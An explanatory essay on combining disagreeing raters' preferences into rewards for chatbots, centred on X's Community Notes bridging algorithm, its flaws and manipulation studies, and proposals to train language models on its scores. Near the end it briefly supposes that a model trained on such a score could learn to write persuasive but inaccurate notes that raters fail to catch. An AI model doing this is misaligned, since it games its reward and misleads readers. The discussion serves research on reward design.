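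The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence of shared points of view than it seems. The participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they judged. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable, so choosing one winner discards answers that most raters would have been happy with. A reward model can avoid this by giving two answers the same score.

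### Can a developer avoid pooling?

If the disagreement is real, the developer can keep the two sides' views separate. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that divide raters into groups by demographics or apparent preferences, then fit a reward to each group. Another method fits a small set of rewards whose combined choices match the share of raters who preferred each response, without assigning anyone to a group. Under some assumptions about preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the kinds of rater and how common each is.

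In the example with *p* at 0.55, one reward would rank A first and the other would rank B first. If the chatbot always knew which kind of person it was talking to, it could give everyone their favourite answer, for an average grade of 3.55. Giving everybody B achieves only 3. But the chatbot may guess wrong. If it identifies a person's group correctly with probability *a*, whichever group they belong to, the average grade is

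1.65 + 1.9 × *a*

This is better than giving everybody B only if *a* is above 71 percent. An admirer of frankness loses 1 point from a wrong guess, and an objector loses 3. The chatbot could ask people what they want or show them several answers, but both take up their time. Halpern and colleagues also mention the concern that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

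Choosing at random between the two rewards preserves variety, but its average grade is lower than the compromise's. If the chatbot gives A 55 percent of the time and B otherwise, the average grade is 2.56. The expected grade from people who object to A is 1.35, compared with 3 if the chatbot always gives B.

A developer could instead train one model to predict the full spread of grades. For A, it would predict that 55 percent of people give a 4 and 45 percent give a 0. The chatbot could then ask a question before giving a contested answer, or the developer could subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. If the penalty is half the standard deviation of the grades, A beats B only if more than 90 percent of people give it a 4. Learning the spread takes more grades per answer than learning the average, and the developer still has to choose the size of the penalty.

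Sometimes the system has to behave the same way for everybody. It can be frank with one novelist and gentle with another, but a decision about whether to give dangerous instructions also affects people outside the conversation. In those cases, the developer has to pool the groups' rewards. If each group counts in proportion to its size, B beats A by 3 to 2.2, the same as averaging all the raters' grades. If the two groups count equally, A falls to 2, tying with the vague answer C. If the developer picks the answer that is best for the worst-off group, B wins, but any small group that the developer recognizes could then block an answer that everyone else likes, so whoever defines the groups would have a large influence on the result.

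## Can a rule reward agreement between opposing groups?

A pooling rule can reward agreement between opposing groups even if nobody knows in advance who belongs to which group. The largest working example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Users write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other users grade each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers call this kind of rule a *bridging rule*.

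X originally displayed a note if at least 84 percent of its raters found it helpful, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. A large group of like-minded raters could reach that figure alone, and X replaced the rule in February 2022. Meta has since adopted X's new approach for Facebook. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, people who disagreed about earlier notes must agree that a new one is helpful.

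### The terms of the model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) introduced the model in *Birdwatch*, named after the feature's original title. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each grade like this:

predicted grade = overall level + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's position × note's position)

- The *overall level* reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
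- The *rater's leniency* is how much more or less readily this rater does so.
- The *positions* are points on a line with 0 in the middle. If the rater and the note are on the same side, their product is positive and raises the predicted grade. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers the prediction.
- The *note's quality* is how much better or worse the note does than the other terms predict. X uses this number as the note's score.

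A computer chooses all the numbers at once, including the raters' positions, to fit the grades, so raters who grade the same notes alike end up close together. On X, the line mostly matches the political left and right.

### Four raters and two notes

Suppose the computer has placed three raters at position 1 and a fourth at −1. The overall level and each rater's leniency are both 0.17, their average values on X, so together they add 0.34 to every grade.

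| | Three raters at 1 | Rater at −1 | Average grade | Note's quality | Note's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First note | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Second note | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.49 | −0.17 |

To find a note's quality, we subtract 0.34 from each grade and draw the straight line that best fits the results against the raters' positions. The slope is the note's position, and the height at position 0 is its quality. For the first note, the line runs from −0.34 at position −1 to 0.66 at position 1, so its quality is only 0.16, because the slope accounts for the one-sided support. The second note has the same average grade but scores much higher because its support comes from both sides.

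In this simple case, each side counts equally, however many raters it has. Another hundred supporters at position 1 would raise the first note's average grade to 0.99 but leave its quality at 0.16. The real system must also estimate the raters' positions, and its penalties tend to shift the middle of the line towards the larger side, which gives that side some advantage.

### Why the penalties are unequal

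If all of a note's raters are on the same side, we can't tell from the grades alone whether the note is good or just partisan. Suppose several raters at position 1 all call a note helpful. Subtracting 0.34 from their grade of 1 leaves 0.66 to explain. The note could have a quality of 0.66 and a position of 0, or a quality of 0 and a position of 0.66.

The model settles this by penalizing large numbers. It adds 0.15 times the square of each quality, each leniency and the overall level to the squared errors, but only 0.03 times the square of each position. A quality of 0.11 and a position of 0.55 explain the 0.66 with the smallest total penalty. With equal penalties, both would be 0.33. As Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) note in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, the heavier penalty makes the model attribute as much as possible to positions. A note therefore gets little credit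 for support that its raters' shared leaning could explain.

### The thresholds

X displays a note if its quality is at least 0.40 and its position is within 0.5 of the middle. It labels a note "not helpful" if its quality is −0.08 or lower. Notes with a quality between −0.08 and 0.40 need more grades.

With raters at 1 and −1 and no penalties, for a note to have a quality of 0.40, the two sides' average grades must have a mean of 0.74. If everyone on one side calls the note helpful, about 48 percent of the other side must do so too, assuming the rest call it not helpful.

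Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, counted 1.85 million notes on X up to January 2025. Of these, 88.1 percent were undecided. X was displaying 7.9 percent and had labelled 4.0 percent not helpful.

### Which standard properties does the rule have?

Independence fails because a rater's position depends on how they graded other notes. Suppose a rival to the first note gets a 1 from one of the raters at position 1 and a 0.5 from everyone else. Its quality is 0.24, so it ranks above the first note, whose quality is 0.16. Now suppose one of the raters who gave the rival a 0.5 changes their grades for other notes, which moves them from position 1 to −1. The first note's quality rises to 0.41, and the rival's rises only to 0.29. The first note now ranks higher and passes the threshold for display, although nobody has changed a grade for either note.

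The rule deliberately takes raters' other grades into account, because those grades show whether the raters' agreement is surprising. As a result, the rule satisfies anonymity only in a weak sense. Swapping two raters' grades for a single note can change its score, although swapping their entire records changes nothing.

The failure of monotonicity is harder to defend. Selvam and colleagues proved that a "not helpful" grade can sometimes raise a note's quality. Suppose three raters at position −0.5 call a note helpful, and a fourth rater is at −1. Their formula, with the penalties included, gives these results:

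| Grade from the rater at −1 | Note's quality |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.28 |
| Helpful | 0.35 |
| Not helpful | 0.61 |

All four raters are on the same side, so the line's height at position 0 is an extrapolation. A low grade at the far end tilts the line upwards towards the middle. If moderates on one side like a note and extremists on that side dislike it, the model therefore predicts that the note will be even more popular towards the middle and on the other side, where nobody has graded it.

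The rule also fails the participation criterion, because a fourth rater who grades the note unhelpful raises its score past 0.40 and would do better not to grade it. If the penalties are weak enough, even unanimity can fail. With no penalties and the fourth rater at −0.75, a note that all four raters call helpful scores 0.66. A second note scores 1.16 even though every rater graded it lower, three as "somewhat helpful" and the fourth as "not helpful".

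X also requires at least four "helpful" grades from each side of the line, which would stop these notes. The effect can still occur when most, but not all, raters are on one side.

### Does it choose better notes?

Wojcik and colleagues tested the rule in survey experiments with representative samples of Twitter users. People with different political affiliations were more likely to find a note helpful if this rule had chosen it than if the old 84 percent rule had. On Twitter itself, people who saw a note chosen by the rule were less likely to share the post it was attached to.

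The change of rule may also have affected how people grade. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the switch. Afterwards, raters' positions were less clearly split into two camps, even among those active in both periods. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32 to 39 percent. Ten independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but they judged only 160 notes and the difference could be due to chance. The feature was also growing at the time, so the study can't show that the new rule caused any of these changes.

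Agreement between opposing groups often doesn't last. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2 percent later lost their helpful status. After a note was displayed, raters with views similar to its author's graded it more positively, and raters with opposing views graded it more negatively.

Some grading is organized. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes tow center speaks to contributors* describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 followers on the messaging service Telegram to grade the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note had lost that status. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the appeal worked.

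### Biased and dishonest raters

Nobody knows the true quality of real notes, so Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated notes whose quality they set. They ran X's published code on about 1.8 million grades from 10,750 simulated raters on 20,000 notes, with the grades spread as unevenly as on X. They then compared the notes the code would publish with the notes that deserved publication.

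In a smaller test where every rater graded every note, the code missed only 1.3 percent of the helpful notes. With realistic gaps in the data, it usually missed more than 40 percent, and more than 80 percent if raters varied greatly in leniency. When the notes themselves were highly polarized, almost 80 percent of those it published should not have been published. Many of these errors may have been small, though. With honest, unpolarized raters, the published notes were on average only about 1 percent less helpful than the notes that should have been published.

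The simulation then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. If about 12 percent of raters always did this, the system published no helpful notes. X's code has a filter that removes raters whose grades match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time, but once dishonest raters exceeded about 12 percent, they changed the outcomes enough to pass it. A group that targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20 percent of raters to suppress all of them, and the other side's notes were unaffected. Depending on polarization and which notes raters chose to grade, as few as 5 percent of raters could suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes.

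Truong and colleagues judged notes only by the basic limits on quality and position, without X's other checks. Apart from the dishonest ones, their simulated raters behaved as the model assumes, so real raters could cause errors that the simulation doesn't show.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose a remedy in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. The current model adjusts for raters' leniency and position, then gives them all the same influence on a note's estimated quality. The proposed model multiplies the note's quality by a *sensitivity* for each rater, which is high if the rater's past grades followed the quality the model estimated from everyone's grades.

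Suppose that, after this allowance, one rater's grade is 0.6 higher than expected and another's is 0.4 lower. If both raters have equal influence, the note's quality is 0.1. If their sensitivities are 1 and 0.2 respectively, the note's quality is 0.5.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million grades for about 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many grades, their version needed 26 to 40 percent fewer grades to be as accurate as the current model. They measured accuracy as closeness to the estimate a model would reach with unlimited grades, so the scores settle sooner but are not necessarily closer to the truth. The new version also reduced the effect of simulated coordinated attacks, but they say raters might still be able to gain by grading dishonestly. It could also reduce the influence of a rater who disagrees with the consensus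 for good reasons.

### Can a group fake agreement?

A bridging rule is harder to manipulate than a vote count, because many accounts that appear to share the same views add little to a note's score. But the rule infers those views from past grades, which people can choose strategically, so a coordinated group could appear to come from both sides and then agree about a particular note.

Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, used past data from X to estimate how much coordinated grading could raise a note's quality score. They took notes with at least ten grades and scores below the median. For up to 10.7 percent of these, fewer than ten coordinated grades would have raised the score above 0.40. No note below −0.05, their threshold for "not helpful", could have been raised that far with so few grades.

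These figures describe the core model alone and leave out several of X's safeguards:

- X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar grading patterns and can discard their grades.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters.
- It uses the reasons that raters give for their grades to identify inaccurate or abusive notes.

The estimates also ignore the extra grades that a note attracts once displayed, and those grades may well get a bad note removed. Because of the study, X now also recalculates each note's score using only grades it asked people for. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, X doesn't display the note. This makes manipulation harder because a group can't easily choose which notes its members are asked about.

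### A second line of division

The model has one line, so it can represent only one kind of disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted a two-line version to 212.9 million grades from 1.07 million raters. The first line matched left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news outlets.

To check that the second line was real, the researchers predicted grades left out of the fit. Adding the second line reduced the typical error from 0.309 to 0.290, while a third made almost no further difference. They also estimated raters' positions without any notes about COVID or Ukraine. These positions still helped predict how the same people graded notes on those subjects, so the second line doesn't just separate topics.

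Disagreement about institutions greatly reduces a note's chance of display. Among notes that had at least 100 grades and hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5 percent of those that caused little disagreement about institutions, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most.

Switching to a two-line model wouldn't by itself get more of these notes published, because their quality scores were low in both versions. X would have to decide whether to require agreement along both lines, which would be stricter than the current rule, or accept it along either one, which would be more lenient.

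### What if the score were a training reward?

X uses the quality score to select notes that people have already written. *Supernotes* (2024) extends this to notes written by a language model. The model writes many candidates, simulated raters grade them, and the candidate with the highest Community Notes score is selected. The score doesn't change the language model.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a rule that rewards agreement between opposing groups to train a language model, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would grade a new note. The developer would calculate the note's quality score from these predictions and train the language model to write notes that score higher. Human raters would still decide which notes to display. The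 paper presents this as a research agenda, not an experiment.

The score would reward different things in training, because training has no threshold for display. If the simulated raters' positions average 0 and there are no penalties, a note's quality is its average grade minus a constant. Every rater then has equal influence, which prevents the problem with monotonicity. But an answer that one side grades 1 and the other grades 0 would score the same as an answer that everyone grades 0.5. X displays neither, since both have a quality of 0.16, which is below its threshold, but training would favour both equally over any answer with a lower score.

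In the novelist example, suppose the frank answer's three admirers are at position 1 and its two objectors at −1. If we divide the grades by 4 to fit the 0-to-1 scale, the cautious answer scores 0.41 and the frank and vague answers both score 0.16. Counting the two groups equally gives the same order. A developer who wants a reward that is high only when both sides approve would need to add a threshold or use the lower of the two sides' grades.

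A chatbot developer would also have much less data for placing raters on a line. The notes that Andreou and Sirivianos studied had a median of 37 grades each, compared with three or four per answer in NVIDIA's data. The main division among raters might not be political. If they mostly disagreed about length, the score would reward answers that suited both those who like long answers and those who like short ones.

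X can also leave most notes undecided, but a chatbot usually has to say something. If no candidate answer has support from both sides, training will still push the chatbot towards whichever answer scores highest.

### Bland answers and unpopular truths

Li and colleagues warn that training only on the predicted score would lead to "a safe, bland optimum". A language model might learn a single inoffensive style. It might also learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, because raters judge how helpful a note seems and can miss errors. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding originality in style or approach, and giving human raters AI tools that check a note's sources and present arguments for and against it.

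A more serious objection is that the rule can suppress a true claim that one side rejects. Suppose a note correctly reports a crime statistic, and everyone on one side calls it helpful but only a fifth of the other side does. With equal weight for each side, its quality is 0.26, so X doesn't display it. The formula measures truth only through the raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2 percent of notes about scams but only 9.0 percent of those about COVID and vaccines and 6.7 percent of those about immigration. This is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it, because notes on the last two subjects may also be less accurate.

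Advocates such as Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, reply that bridging is meant to increase understanding and trust between groups that continue to disagree. They contrast it with ranking posts by the attention each attracts, which can reward people for being divisive. Wojcik and colleagues add that readers may reject a well-sourced note because its wording seems combative. A bridging rule then gives writers a reason to word the same facts in a way the other side will accept.

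This reply works when people object to the wording, but not when they reject the fact itself. It also works better for notes than for chatbots. If X withholds a true note, the post stays uncorrected, but someone can still write a better note. A chatbot trained on the same score may learn to leave the disputed fact out of its answers to everyone, including people who ask for it.
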